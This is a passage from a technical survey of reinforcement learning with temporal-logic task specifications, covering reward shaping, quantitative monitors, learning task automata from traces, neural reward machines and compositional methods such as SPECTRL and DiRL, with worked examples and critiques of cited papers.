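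For the running task with γ = 0.9, "key held" has the value 1, because the label {door} earns the reward immediately. "No key" has the value 0.9, but only if the program leaves out the label {key, door}. That label would complete the task in one step, so both states would have the value 1 and the same potential. Because the method allows any label to come next, a designer should exclude labels that the map makes impossible.

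Camacho and colleagues then set the potential to *minus* the value. The table compares the extra terms under their choice with those under the opposite sign:

| Event | Ordinary reward | Extra term, Φ = −v | Extra term, Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key, and nothing happens | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| the agent fetches the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| key held, and nothing happens | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| the agent opens the door with the key | 1 | 1 | −1 |
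| the agent touches lava without the key | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| the agent touches lava with the key | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Camacho and colleagues say that the minus sign encourages the agent to complete the task, and it does double the reward at the door. They also note that it rewards their office robot for stepping on decorations, which is equivalent to touching lava here. This doesn't change the optimal policy. An agent that walks straight into lava gets a return of 0.9 instead of 0, and one that opens the door after six moves gets 1.49 instead of 0.59, so both gain 0.9.

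The sign can still affect how fast the agent learns. Writing Q̂ = Q + Φ turns the shaped Q-learning update into the ordinary one, so shaping has the same effect as starting the Q-table at Φ(q) instead of zero. With Φ = v, the table starts at or above the true values, so the Q-value of a fruitless move falls and the agent tries something else. With Φ = −v, the Q-value of a fruitless move rises, so the agent tends to repeat it. By this argument the plus sign should work better, but Camacho and colleagues report results only for the minus sign.

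Even so, this shaping sped up QRM in the office and craft worlds but not in the water world. Camacho and colleagues call the exception counter-intuitive and leave it unexplained. The water world was the only environment where they used neural networks and the only one with continuous positions, so either could be the cause.

*RECREG* (2026), a paper on shielding, uses a version of the ColourBomb grid to test a potential based on the shortest path through the automaton. The potential made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy, while shaping based on cycles led to an optimal one. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about which policies are optimal, because a particular training run may still fail to find one.

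When the labels are unreliable, the program may have only a probability for each machine state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) then uses the expected potential. If the potential is 0.9 for "no key" and 1 for "key held", and there is a 70% chance that the agent has the key, the expected potential is 0.97.

### Bonuses the agent can collect repeatedly

A simpler idea is to give a fixed bonus for every useful automaton transition, but this can go wrong when the automaton has a cycle. For example, a cleaning robot with the requirement G(spill → F clean) has an automaton with the states "nothing to clean" and "open spill". Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 each time it returns to "nothing to clean". If it can cause spills itself, it can make a mess on one move and clean it up on the next, forever, which is the same problem as with the arrow tiles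 in the boat race. With γ = 0.9, this loop has a return of 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … ≈ 4.7, while a robot that never spills anything gets 0.

A potential prevents this. If "open spill" has potential −1 and "nothing to clean" has potential 0, the robot receives −0.9 for the spill and 1 for cleaning it up one move later. Discounting reduces that 1 to 0.9, so the robot gains nothing from the cycle.

A fixed bonus can change the best policy even if the agent can collect it only once. In the earlier map with two keys, the agent can reach the nearer key in 2 moves and finish the task in 12 total, or reach the other key in 3 moves and finish in 7 total. With a bonus b for fetching a key, the first route is worth 0.9b + 0.31 and the second is worth 0.81b + 0.53. If b is above about 2.4, the optimal policy is to take the first route, although it is longer.

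### Degrees of truth

A potential on automaton states changes only when the automaton does. While the agent is looking for the key, it gets the same extra term in every cell, so the reward doesn't tell it whether it is getting closer. Omar Adalat and Francesco Belardinelli raise this objection to shaping with reward machines in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*. Their alternative is a quantitative version of LTLf, in which each proposition has a value between 0 and 1, such as how close the agent is to the door. The operators then combine numbers:

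| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| F φ | the largest value of φ from now on |
| G φ | the smallest value of φ from now on |

If every proposition is exactly 0 or 1, these rules give ordinary LTLf. A *quantitative reward monitor* updates the formula's value after each step and pays it as a reward, multiplied by a weight. It keeps running maxima and minima in *registers*, which are stored numbers. The running task needs three registers:

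- K, the highest value of key so far
- V, the highest value so far of the smaller of K and door
- N, the lowest value so far of 1 − lava

The reward is the smaller of V and N. In this episode, it rises at every step after the first:

| Step | key | door | lava | K | V | N | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
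| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A monitor for the ordinary formula would give rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The denser reward lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping because it also rewards near misses. An agent that gets as close as 0.6 to the key and then goes to the door still receives 0.6 at the door, although it never had the key.

Adalat and Belardinelli add a stricter rule for safety formulas. After a violation, the monitor outputs a reward of zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode, and this can block the rewards from all other formulas.

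The published definitions have two gaps. The registers contain the memory of the task, but the product MDP adds only the monitor's own state to the agent's state, and the monitor's state changes in the same way whatever the labels are. In the corridor, the agent's state in cell 2 would again not record whether it has been to the key. The theorem that such an agent can act optimally holds only if the agent's state also includes the registers.

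The printed register updates also seem wrong for nested formulas. In the paper's example, ¬a U (a ∧ F b), they combine the *current* value of a with the highest value of b so far. On the trace {a}, {b}, this gives 0 at both steps, although the trace satisfies the formula. The register K above avoids this by storing the earlier event, and the code behind the experiments may do the same.

*Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) also rewards progress within a formula, by recording the status of every subformula over time. It presents a reward machine built on these records, but only as a concept.

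### Results in twelve environments

Adalat and Belardinelli compared a quantitative monitor, a Boolean monitor and each environment's hand-written reward. Six environments are small grids, where the agents used Q-learning with tables. The other six are physics simulations, where they used neural networks. The measure is *task completion*, a score for the end of each episode that the agent never sees. These are the averages over all training episodes, in per cent, with the best in bold:

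| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | **99.07** | 4.84 | 94.77 |
| Cartpole | **44.67** | 30.92 | 33.34 |
| Mountain Car | 39.82 | 37.04 | **42.28** |
| Pendulum | **74.39** | 45.03 | 72.11 |
| Bipedal Walker | **16.78** | 7.43 | 14.43 |
| Lunar Lander | **57.45** | 43.44 | 45.61 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86 | **62.16** | 58.96 |
| Cliff Walking | **85.33** | 84.38 | 84.95 |
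| Taxi | **71.19** | 46.50 | 52.76 |
| Island Navigation | **96.81** | 76.37 | 76.72 |
| Conveyor Belt | **60.96** | 27.1 | 28.70 |
| Sokoban | 50.23 | 52.00 | **53.15** |

The quantitative monitor scored higher than the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments. Frozen Lake is a clear exception to the abstract's claim that quantitative monitors "consistently subsume" Boolean ones, because the Boolean monitor led there by 3.2 points, with confidence intervals of only ±0.1. The quantitative monitor's advantage was very large in Acrobot and large in Pendulum, both of which involve swinging something upright. It was 5 to 7 points in Bipedal Walker, Taxi and Mountain Car, and below 2.5 points in the six other environments where it led.

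Adalat and Belardinelli explain that grids benefit less because the straight-line distance to a goal ignores obstacles, so a reward based on it can lead the agent into dead ends. In grids, they often used true-or-false propositions instead. They argue that a designer who can't find a good measure can always fall back on the Boolean version and lose nothing. That is true of what the logic can express, but a designer can still pick a poor measure.

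Hand-written rewards were best in nine environments, by about 32 points in Conveyor Belt and 20 in Island Navigation. This may be partly because the formulas used only what the agent can observe, while some hand-written rewards also used information it cannot observe.

The completion score may favour the quantitative monitor over the Boolean one. In Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, the score averages two numbers, one for the cart's position and one for the pole's angle. The quantitative formulas use the same two numbers as propositions. The table also averages over all of training, so it mixes the speed of learning with the quality of the final policy.

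### Relabelling failed episodes

Hindsight experience replay, a method from 2017, learns from failures by changing the goal afterwards. If a robot was supposed to reach one point but ended up at another, the program stores the episode a second time with the point it reached as the goal, so the copy counts as a success. A neural network that takes the goal as an input can learn from this copy how to reach similar goals.

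An ordinary proposition such as "at the goal" has no coordinates to change. *Do It for HER* therefore uses a version of LTLf whose propositions can be formulas of arithmetic. One of its tasks, for a simulated car in a car park, is

F((x + 0.2)² + (y + 0.08)² < 0.03² ∧ X F((x − a)² + (y − b)² < 0.03²))

The car has to pass within 0.03 of a checkpoint and later come within 0.03 of the point (a, b). The program replaces each inequality with a letter, which gives the LTLf formula F(p ∧ X F g), and a standard tool translates this into a DFA. At every step, a solver for arithmetic formulas determines which letters are true, so nobody has to program a labelling function. The method excludes formulas that compare a variable's current value with its value at the next step, because reasoning about these is undecidable in general.

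Relabelling alone is not enough if the car misses the checkpoint. The automaton still requires p, so moving the goal to where the car ended up doesn't complete the task. The paper solves this by first copying the episode for every automaton state, as in CRM, and then relabelling the copies too. In one copy, the checkpoint counts as already passed, so relabelling turns that copy into an example of a successful final approach.

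The experiments compared this combination with each method alone and with neither, over 20 runs, on four tasks in the car park and three for a two-jointed robot arm. Only the combination learned the hardest task, in which the car has to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a given space at the right angle. It was the best method or close to it in the other parking tasks. No method was best in all the robot arm tasks, but the combination learned faster in two of the three.

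None of the seven formulas contains a requirement of the form G ¬lava. Changing the goal can't make an episode successful if the agent has touched lava, so the method may help less when most failures happen that way. The experiments also don't include potential-based shaping, which needs no extra stored episodes.

### Learning a reward from ranked episodes

All the methods so far need numbers for the rewards. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use the DFA only to decide which of two episodes is better, and then train a neural network to produce rewards that agree with these preferences. The approach resembles learning from human preferences, with the DFA in place of the human. It has four steps:

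1. The agent collects episodes, at first with a random policy.
2. A program gives each episode the score w_s × (subgoals completed in the right order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal), with w_s much larger than w_d.
3. For each pair of episodes, the network's total rewards R should be higher for the better one by at least a margin m. The training loss is max(0, m − (R(better) − R(worse))).
4. The agent learns a policy in the product MDP from the network's rewards.

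The *static* version does this once, while the *dynamic* version repeats it from the first step with each new policy until performance is stable.

Suppose w_s = 10 and w_d = 1. An episode in which the agent fetches the key and stops 3 cells from the door scores 7. One in which it stops next to the key scores −1, so the program ranks the first episode higher. Only the order of the scores matters, so the weights need no fine-tuning. The score has no term for lava, so a designer would have to add one for the running task.

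Alinejad and colleagues prove that the learned policy is close to optimal under strong assumptions. One is that a preferred episode's true return is always higher by at least some fixed amount. This is false if the true return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, because the program also ranks failed episodes against each other, and they all have a return of 0. The theorem must therefore refer to an objective that already rewards partial progress. Another assumption is that the network's total rewards are close to the true returns. Rankings can't ensure this, since doubling all the network's rewards leaves every ranking unchanged.

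The experiments cover four grids with up to 8 × 8 cells, a vehicle with limited energy on hilly ground, and a warehouse robot. The main measure is reward relative to total steps taken. The dynamic version did best in two of the grids after enough training, and both versions were competitive in the other two. In the vehicle and warehouse tasks, both versions beat all the baselines, including a hand-written reward and a plain bonus of 1 for each completed subgoal.

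These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. The preference score includes the distance to the next subgoal, which is not in the automaton and which the automaton-based baselines didn't use. The reward-machine baseline used plain Q-learning, without counterfactual experience, and the paper gives its subgoal bonus as 1 in the main text but 5 in the appendix. Another baseline used potential-based shaping, but the paper defines the potential as the number of transitions still needed to reach acceptance, without a minus sign. With γ = 0.9, an agent two transitions from acceptance would lose 1.1 for making progress and 0.2 for standing still. If the code uses the same formula, this baseline may have learned more slowly than potential-based shaping normally would.

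## From 2019: learning when the automaton or the labels are not given

The methods described so far need a formula, an automaton built from it and a working labelling function, but any of these can be missing. An agent may receive rewards for a task without knowing the automaton behind them. It may have the automaton but no way to recognise a key in a camera image. Or a person may know what they want but be unable to write it as a formula.

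### Two traces that need different states

Suppose an agent in the corridor sometimes gets a reward and doesn't know why. It records two traces, shortened here by leaving out most of the empty labels:

- ∅, {door}, with no reward
- ∅, {key}, {door}, with a reward at the last step

Adding {door} to the history ∅, {key} produces a reward, but adding it to the history ∅ does not. If an automaton were in the same state after both histories, {door} would take it to the same next state, and it would accept both traces or neither. Any correct automaton must therefore be in different states after these histories. Neither state is accepting, because the agent has no reward yet, so the automaton needs a third state for the rewarded trace.

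Three states are enough, but the two traces do not determine many of the transitions. After ∅, {door}, the automaton could be in "no key", which is correct, or in "key held", in which case opening the door twice would earn the reward. A third trace, ∅, {door}, {door} with no reward, rules this out. Until the agent has tried that trace, even the smallest automaton that fits the data can be wrong.

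### Merging, searching and asking

*State merging* starts from a tree with one state for every beginning of a recorded trace. The tree for the two traces has five states, counting the one before any label. It fits the data but does not generalize to new traces. The algorithm then merges pairs of states, unless this would put a rewarded and an unrewarded history in the same state. One merge can force others. For example, merging the states for ∅ and ∅, {key} would also merge the two states that follow on {door}, only one of which is rewarded, so the algorithm rejects it. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, point out that a wrong merge does more damage the earlier it happens. Algorithms therefore tend to start with the pairs for which they have the most evidence.

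Other methods search for the smallest automaton that fits the traces. They can use a SAT solver, which is software that decides whether a set of true-or-false constraints can all hold at once. The solver checks whether any automaton with one state fits the traces, then any with two states, and so on until one fits.

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* chooses its own examples. It sends a teacher two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, it submits a trace, and the teacher answers whether the automaton should accept it. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a trace that the automaton classifies wrongly. In the example, L* could discover the missing state by asking about {door} after each of the two histories. L* needs a number of queries polynomial in the size of the smallest correct DFA.

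Being able to choose examples matters a great deal. Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* that deciding whether any automaton with n states fits a given set of data is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. Gaon and Brafman cite a 1989 result by Kearns and Valiant that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every DFA from random examples, even approximately. These are worst-case results, and the automata for most robot tasks are small.

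### Using the environment as the teacher

In reinforcement learning, nobody answers the queries of L*, so Gaon and Brafman let the agent answer them by acting. For a membership query, the agent tries to produce exactly the requested trace and sees whether it gets a reward. For an equivalence query, it uses the proposed automaton until a reward contradicts that automaton. They compared this approach with state merging, combining each with Q-learning and with R-max, which estimates transition probabilities and treats rarely tried actions as very rewarding.

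Their simplest environment is a slot machine with several arms. In one task, the agent earns a reward by playing arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. Training lasted 4 million steps, or 200,000 episodes. L* did much better than state merging because the agent can produce any trace just by choosing arms. Agents given the correct automaton at the start needed fewer than 100,000 steps.

The other environment is a 5 × 5 grid with two stains to clean and two fruits to put in a basket. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.6. Training lasted 25 million steps, and each result is an average over 11 runs:

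| Reward for picking a fruit | Learning method | Automaton given | State merging | L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once all stains are clean | R-max | optimal after about 2 million steps | good policy after about 8 million | little progress |
| the same, but paid three steps later and only for the first fruit | Q-learning | optimal after about 3 million | optimal after about 3 million | poor |
| directly after two moves to the right | both | optimal | stuck on a suboptimal policy | optimal within about 10 million |

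No combination with a learned automaton found an optimal policy when the agent could earn both the first and the last of these rewards. Gaon and Brafman suspect that finding one reward kept the agents from exploring enough to find the other.

The numbers are large partly because these automata read the whole environment state instead of a few labels. To answer a membership query, the agent has to pass through an exact sequence of positions. If each move works 60% of the time, a given sequence of ten moves succeeds in about 0.6% of attempts. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the program records the trace as unrewarded, which may be wrong.

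Gaon and Brafman prove that the version with L* converges to an optimal policy if the underlying learning method does and the agent keeps trying every action. But the proof assumes that the agent can eventually produce any trace L* queries. If L* queries an impossible trace, such as one in which the robot jumps across the room, the algorithm as printed would keep trying to produce it forever.

In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020), the agent uses L* to learn a machine with a reward on each transition, like the simple reward machines of 2018. The agent knows the environment's transition probabilities, has a labelling function and can restart at any time. If L* queries a sequence that can't occur in the environment, any answer will do, because the answer never affects how well a policy performs.

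In Rens and Raskin's main experiment, the agent has to find a treasure map, buy equipment or hire a guide, fetch the treasure and sell it to a jeweller. Actions failed 5%, 15% or 25% of the time, with ten trials at each rate. The agent learned the correct machine in all 30 trials, after an average of 244, 341 and 244 attempts at membership queries respectively. The standard deviations for 5% and 25% are also identical, so one set of figures may be a copying error. An attempt can take many moves, which they don't count, so the results don't show how much experience the agent needed.

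### Treating the automaton's state as hidden

Abate and colleagues use statistics in place of queries. Their agent sees its cell, the cell's labels and the reward, but not the automaton's state. The product MDP then becomes a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state an observer can infer only from indirect signs. The method has three steps:

1. The agent moves at random, and the program estimates the transition probabilities between cells. It then makes one copy of this map for each automaton state, with a small probability of moving between copies. The Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method for hidden Markov models, adjusts the probabilities to make the recorded episodes as likely as possible.
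2. The program extracts the automaton. If two moves from the same cell and automaton state produce the same label, they must lead to the same automaton state, so the program merges the results.
3. It removes each label that isn't needed to explain the rewards, and minimises what remains.

The user has to guess the number of automaton states, but a guess that is too high only produces duplicate states. The experiments used grids of up to 5 × 5 cells and automata of up to five states, for tasks such as "get coffee, serve it to the guest on the couch, then go upstairs". The first step takes nearly all the time. For the largest case, the second step took 0.43 seconds and the third under a millisecond. For a five-state automaton in a 3 × 3 grid, a SAT-based program given the same data timed out after 150,000 seconds (nearly 42 hours).

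These experiments do not test the hardest part of the problem, which is learning from rare successes. Abate and colleagues chose the episode length so that random moves completed the task in 20% to 50% of episodes. In the earlier five-step example, a random agent completes the task once in 100,000 episodes, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

Even unlimited data may not determine the automaton. Suppose a mat lies in front of the only door, so that the agent always crosses it just before reaching the door. The tasks "key, then door" and "key, then mat, then door" then produce the same rewards in every possible episode. Abate and colleagues prove that such ambiguity can occur even if the agent knows the product MDP exactly. In their third step, they choose the automaton that needs fewer labels. This is a sensible guess, but if the mat does matter, the agent can discover this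 only in a building where it can walk around the mat. Gaon and Brafman saw a related effect in which some learned automata partly encoded where objects lay on the map. In one case, such an automaton led to a slightly better policy than the correct one, though the information about object locations would be useless on a different map.

### When the environment itself depends on history

In all of these methods, only the reward depends on history. In a *regular decision process*, the probabilities of the next state also depend on history, through a finite automaton. For example, the state of an agent at a locked door might record its position but not whether it has the key. Pushing the door then has different results after different histories, and the agent cannot predict them from its position alone. Given the right automaton, the environment state and automaton state together determine the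 probabilities, so the agent can learn in the product as before. But the automaton is harder to find. With deterministic rewards, a single pair of traces can prove that two histories need different automaton states. If pushing the door works 80% of the time after one history and 70% after another, the agent has to repeat both many times to tell them apart.

### How small labelling errors add up

The earlier key detector had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step. If a lava detector has the same error rate and its errors are independent, the automaton ends in the rejecting sink in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of 100-step episodes, even if the agent never touches lava. To keep false failures below 5% of episodes, the detector could raise a false alarm in only about one step in 2,000.

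A designer could also change the formula to G ¬(lava ∧ X lava), which forbids lava labels only when two occur in a row. The probability of a false failure then falls to about 1%. But a real touch that lasts a single step would go unpunished, and the estimate is wrong if errors tend to occur on consecutive steps, as they would if the detector mistook a red carpet for lava.

### Automata that read probabilities

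A neural network that recognises objects usually outputs probabilities, and an automaton can use these directly. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, use a matrix version of the DFA, like the one behind the logic loss, with one matrix per label. It keeps a probability for each automaton state, and the update after each step is

new probabilities = Σ P(label) × (old probabilities × matrix of that label)

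where the sum is over all labels. For the running task, suppose the network first reports {key} with probability 0.7, ∅ with 0.2 and {lava} with 0.1, and at the next step {door} with 0.9 and ∅ with 0.1:

| | no key | key held | done | lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first step | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| After the second step | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.1 |

The agent's policy receives these four numbers in place of a single automaton state. This is better than committing to the most likely label, but errors still add up because the update treats the uncertainty at each step as independent. If the agent stands on the same reddish tile for ten steps, and the network gives lava a probability of 10% each time, the probability of being in the sink state rises to 65%. It should stay at 10%, since the tile either is lava or isn't.

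The update is differentiable, meaning that a small change in the network's output causes a small, computable change in the result. The labelling function can therefore be learned from rewards. Umili and colleagues assume that the agent is given the automaton and the reward attached to each of its states, but not how to recognise a pickaxe or a door. A network predicts the labels, the automaton converts them into predicted rewards, and training reduces the gap between predicted and observed rewards. Meanwhile, the agent learns its policy from the environment state and the current probabilities. They call the combination a *neural reward machine*.

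Experiments in grids inspired by Minecraft compared the neural reward machine with a reward machine that had the correct labels and a recurrent neural network that had only the rewards. The agent observed either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 pixel image, and each setting had ten runs. When the reward depended on the distance to acceptance in the automaton, the machine with correct labels always reached the maximum score of 100, and the neural reward machine came close, especially with coordinates. The recurrent network converged to worse policies.

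With a reward only for success or permanent failure, all three did worse. On tasks without forbidden objects, the machine with correct labels reached 70 to 80 and then declined, while the neural reward machine did only slightly better than the recurrent network. On tasks with forbidden objects, both machines ended near 0 because the agents avoided the forbidden objects but didn't complete the task. Forbidden objects are easier to recognise because touching one immediately affects the reward. A single reward at the end gives little information about which earlier images showed which objects.

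Some labels can't be learned from rewards. In the task F key ∧ F door, swapping the two labels doesn't change the rewards, so a network that labels every key as a door and every door as a key still predicts them perfectly. The mistake matters only when the agent gets a task such as F(key ∧ F door), where the order matters.

Learning the labels also makes it harder to reuse experience. An algorithm that stores past moves also stores the automaton probabilities computed at the time, which go out of date as the network improves. Umili and colleagues warn that counterfactual experiences based on wrong labels may harm learning, and they leave combining such experiences with learned labels to future work.

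They also tested DeepDFA on surveillance videos, where the task was to tell from each person's movements whether two people were meeting, moving together or neither. DeepDFA and a similar earlier system, NeSyA, both had an F1 score of 0.85, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. According to the paper's text, the purely neural methods stayed below 0.75, but the results table lists one at 0.78. The difference between the two systems and the neural methods is weak evidence, because there were only three test videos and they chose the best of three learning rates by test score.

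### Evaluating the formula without an automaton

Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, skip the automaton and compute a degree of truth directly from the formula, like the quantitative monitors discussed earlier. They compare three ways to define "and" and "or" for numbers between 0 and 1. "Always" combines the values at all steps with "and", and "eventually" combines them with "or". The last two columns apply these rules to an episode of 100 steps in which the network gives lava and door a value of 0.01 at every step:

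| Semantics | x and y | x or y | G ¬lava | F door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller value | the larger value | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, but at least 0 | x + y, but at most 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the Gödel version gives sensible values here. Under Łukasiewicz semantics, a hundred faint signs of a door add up to certainty. But the Gödel value depends only on the single step with the strongest sign of lava or of a door, so training on one episode corrects the network's output only at that step.

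The Gödel version is also the only one of the three that preserves all the usual equivalences between temporal operators. For example, weak until ("a until b, or a forever") is normally equivalent to (a U b) ∨ G a. Over two steps where a has the values 0.5 and 0.4 and b has 0.6 and 0.7, the Product version gives 0.764 for weak until but 0.792 for the longer formula, which counts some ways of satisfying the task twice. A probabilistic DFA gives 0.764 for both if the labels are independent, because both formulas have the same minimal DFA.

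Working without the automaton avoids its worst-case size and lets a program evaluate many steps in parallel. Andreoni and colleagues report that their method matches and sometimes exceeds the accuracy of probabilistic methods, and scales much better. They tested it on classifying image sequences, with no agent choosing actions. A learning agent would still need a record of its progress during the episode, which the automaton otherwise provides.

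### When nobody has written the formula

If a person can perform a task but not write it down, a program can look for a formula that fits their demonstrations. Gaon and Brafman mention a 2019 proposal by Camacho and McIlraith to learn LTLf formulas directly from traces, and expect this to be much more efficient when the task has a short formula. But successful demonstrations alone give little evidence of what is forbidden. If someone fetches the key, opens the door and never touches lava, the trace satisfies the running formula, but it also satisfies F door, F key ∧ F door and *true*, which every trace satisfies. The person may have avoided lava because it was dangerous or because it wasn't on the way. An example of a failure helps more. Labelling the trace {door}, {key} as a failure rules out all three alternatives.

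Software that translates plain English into LTLf has to resolve ambiguities in the English. The same ambiguities often led the two readers in Menghi and colleagues' study to choose different patterns for the same requirement.

Small errors are easy to miss even in standard patterns. Andreoni and colleagues list G(X b → a) as meaning that every b comes immediately after an a. But the one-step trace {b} satisfies the formula, because X b is false at the last step, even though no a comes before the b. Adding the conjunct ¬b fixes this by ruling out b at the first step.

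A program can find such traces. It translates two candidate formulas into DFAs, runs both at once and searches for the shortest trace that only one of them accepts. For F key ∧ F door and F(key ∧ F door), that trace is {door}, {key}. The person then only has to say whether visiting the door and then the key completes the task, which is a membership query with a human as the teacher.

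## From 2019: composing a task from separately learned policies

An agent that has learned one policy for a whole task usually has to start learning again when the task changes. A robot that can fetch a key and then open a door has practised most of what it needs to do the two in reverse order, but its policy covers only the original order. Several methods therefore use the automaton to divide a task into parts, learn a separate policy for each part, and combine the policies by planning.

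### Moves between automaton states

In a reach-avoid task, an agent has to reach one set of states while staying out of another. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every move of a DFA from a state q to a different state q′ is a task of this kind. The agent has to produce a label that leads from q to q′. Until then, it has to avoid all labels that lead to any other state, and it can ignore those that leave the DFA in q. These are the useful moves in the running task's DFA:

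| Move | Reach | Avoid | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key → key held | {key} | {key, door}, any label with lava | ∅, {door} |
| no key → done | {key, door} | {key}, any label with lava | ∅, {door} |
| key held → done | {door}, {key, door} | any label with lava | ∅, {key} |

The table omits the transitions into the rejecting sink. Its first row in LTLf is (¬key ∧ ¬lava) U (key ∧ ¬door ∧ ¬lava).

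A path from the initial state to an accepting state is a sequence of such tasks. If the key and the door are in different places, the label {key, door} never occurs, and the only path is "fetch the key without touching lava, then open the door without touching lava". Where the label can occur, the definition is stricter than necessary, because the agent has to avoid {key, door} on the way to "key held", although that label would complete the whole task. If the episode continues after the door is opened, the agent still has to avoid lava in "done", although it has nothing left to reach.

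### SPECTRL, a small task language

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe SPECTRL, which they first presented in 2019. The language has four constructs:

- *achieve b*: reach a state in which b is true.
- *φ ensuring b*: carry out φ while b stays true.
- *φ₁; φ₂*: carry out φ₁ and then φ₂.
- *φ₁ or φ₂*: carry out at least one of the two.

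Here b is a condition on the environment state. The running task becomes

(achieve key; achieve door) ensuring no_lava

The semicolon splits the episode in two at some step, so the door must come strictly after the key, as in F(key ∧ X F door). The language has no "and" between tasks, so the obvious way to write "visit these five places in any order" is to list all 120 orders. A DFA for the same task needs only 32 states.

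A compiler turns the task into a *task monitor*, an automaton with registers that store numbers. For the drone task "fly to q, then return to p, while avoiding a building and keeping some fuel", the monitor has four registers. Two store how close the drone came to q and p, and the others store its smallest distance from the building and its lowest fuel level. The reward for a completed task is the smallest of the four numbers. The agent's state includes the monitor's state and registers, so it contains all the memory the reward depends on.

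The agent also decides when the monitor moves to its next state. "Reach q" is true anywhere within distance 1 of q, and the register stores 1 minus the distance at the time of this transition. If a drone passes q at distances of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 in successive steps, it should trigger the transition at the second step, which stores 0.7, rather than at the first, which would store only 0.2.

The compiler adds a reward for partial progress. An episode that ends in an unfinished monitor state receives

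α + 2C(d − D) + B

where α measures how close the agent came to the next monitor state, C is an upper bound on the size of α, d is the number of moves the monitor has made (on the longest path to its current state), D is the largest possible d, and B is a lower bound on the reward for finishing. For a simplified monitor of the running task with C = 10, D = 2 and B = 0, an episode without the key earns between −50 and −30, one that ends with the key but not the door earns between −30 and −10, and a complete one earns more than 0. More progress therefore never earns less.

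Jothimurugan and colleagues say that this shaping preserves the optimal policy when actions have deterministic outcomes. It may not when outcomes are random. For example, one policy might complete the task half the time and otherwise never find the key, while another completes it 40% of the time and otherwise ends up with the key. If a completed task earns 0.5 and α is −5 after every failure, a failed run scores −45 under the first policy and −25 under the second. The first policy then averages 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 45 = −22.25 and the second averages 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 25 = −14.8, so the policy that succeeds less often gets the higher shaped reward. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when outcomes are random.

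The experiments used a simulated robot on a plane, with 40 steps per episode and seven tasks that involved visiting up to five targets in a row. The success rate approached 100% in all five runs on the five easier tasks, and in four out of five runs on the two longest. Two baselines did poorly on the three longest tasks. Their policies received only the robot's position and fuel as input, so they had no record of which targets the robot had already visited. The comparison therefore mainly confirms that such tasks need memory. Reward machines were not among the baselines.

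### DiRL: choosing a route by its chance of success

SPECTRL's compiler still produces one learning problem for the whole task. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) introduces DiRL, which translates a SPECTRL task into an acyclic graph whose vertices are regions to reach and whose edges are reach-avoid tasks. The number of vertices grows linearly with the length of the task description. DiRL instead trains one policy per edge and plans a route through the graph.

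Take a map with two keys, A and B, either of which opens the door, and these success rates for the trained policies:

| Route | Start to key | Key to door | Whole route | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| via A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33 |
| via B | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.05 + 0.51 = 0.56 |

Key B is the safer first step, but the route via A is better overall. Success rates multiply along a route, while standard shortest-path algorithms add up costs. DiRL therefore gives each edge the cost −log(success rate), so that the route with the lowest total cost has the highest product. It then follows Dijkstra's algorithm, which always continues from the nearest vertex it has not yet processed:

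1. DiRL trains policies from the start to A and to B and estimates their success rates by running them. The costs are 0.11 and 0.05.
2. B is nearest, so DiRL trains a policy from B to the door. The door is now at a distance of 0.56.
3. A, at 0.11, is nearer than the door, so DiRL trains a policy from A to the door. This reduces the door's distance to 0.33.
4. The door is now the nearest unprocessed vertex. DiRL stops and returns the route via A.

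DiRL can save work by training a policy only when the algorithm needs its success probability. If the agent reached A only half the time, A would be at a distance of 0.69, further away than the door. DiRL would then stop without training a policy from A to the door, since even a perfect one would give the route through A only a 50% chance of success.

### Why it matters where a policy ends

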